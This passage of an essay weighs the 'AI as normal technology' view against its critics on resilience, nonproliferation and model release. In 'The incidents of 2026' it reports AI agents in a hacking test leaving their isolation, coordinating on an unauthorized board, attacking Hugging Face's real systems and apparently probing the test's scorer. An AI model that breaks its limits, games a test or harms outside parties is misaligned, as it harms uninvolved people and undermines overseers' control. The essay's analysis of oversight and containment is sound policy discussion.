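Their main principle is resilience, the ability to limit damage wherever it comes from. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they trust email filters and secure browsers more than training the model to refuse. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already too widespread for these limits to work, and that the limits would concentrate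 power in a few companies and leave society badly exposed if somebody stole or leaked a restricted model.

The disagreement about timelines directly affects policy on releasing powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making these models widely available would help if AI is a normal technology but could make superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so governments can't easily reverse this policy if the skeptics turn out to be wrong.

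Critics of these skeptics mostly accept that AI will change the economy slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the skeptics are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. She allows that the effects may be gradual "at first", but objects to the skeptics' conclusion that AI is therefore like past technologies. A slow start is weak evidence about what comes later, especially if AI begins to do AI research.

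The journalist Derek Thompson raised a more immediate objection. He agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because new abilities can surprise even its developers. He thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

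Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow deployment, one of Brooks's main reasons for doubting the hype, therefore gives no protection against misuse. Their case for calm depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers. They point out that programs have for years searched software for flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, but they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also say that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

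They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all three. Restricting a few companies is much easier. They think restrictions can gain a few months at most, because freely available models are so close behind the best ones. Defenders, they argue, should use those months to prepare. This is sensible, but their main policy depends on governments building resilience, which they say governments have so far failed to do.

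### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, published in August, the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

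METR found no sign that the agents were motivated by hatred of people. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This is very close to what Russell warned about, since the agents were competent and, in pursuing a goal, harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The harm also didn't require physical dexterity. The incident doesn't refute Brooks's claim that malevolent AI is far off, because the agents weren't malevolent, but it shows that machines can harm people without malevolence.

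A defender of Brooks could call these agents the annoying machines he expected to come first. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and people discovered it and responded. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and then, according to Axios, paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. OpenAI, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research all published reports, so other developers could learn from what had happened.

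The details are less reassuring about how well people notice warnings. The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI's technical report says the company worked out only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other warnings took even longer to reach the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* illustrates the danger of underreporting with a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both happened before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light after it. LawAI also warns that the European Union's reporting requirement for such incidents has important limits. Brooks assumed that people would learn from each generation of badly behaved machines, which requires that they hear about the incidents.

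The pace of AI progress is also a problem for his argument. He imagined that people would have a long time to get used to each kind of machine, but less than four years after ChatGPT came out, hundreds of AI agents were attacking a company together. If safety research takes 15 years, four years of warning is much too little.

The attack on Hugging Face also tests a claim in "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paper clips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's agents did fail a test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the test led to a real attack.

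The incident supports the remedy they propose more than it supports their reassurance. Tighter limits on what the agents could reach and closer monitoring are the kinds of control they recommend. But a developer must have those controls in place before testing a dangerous system, so it can't wait for a failed test to show they are necessary.
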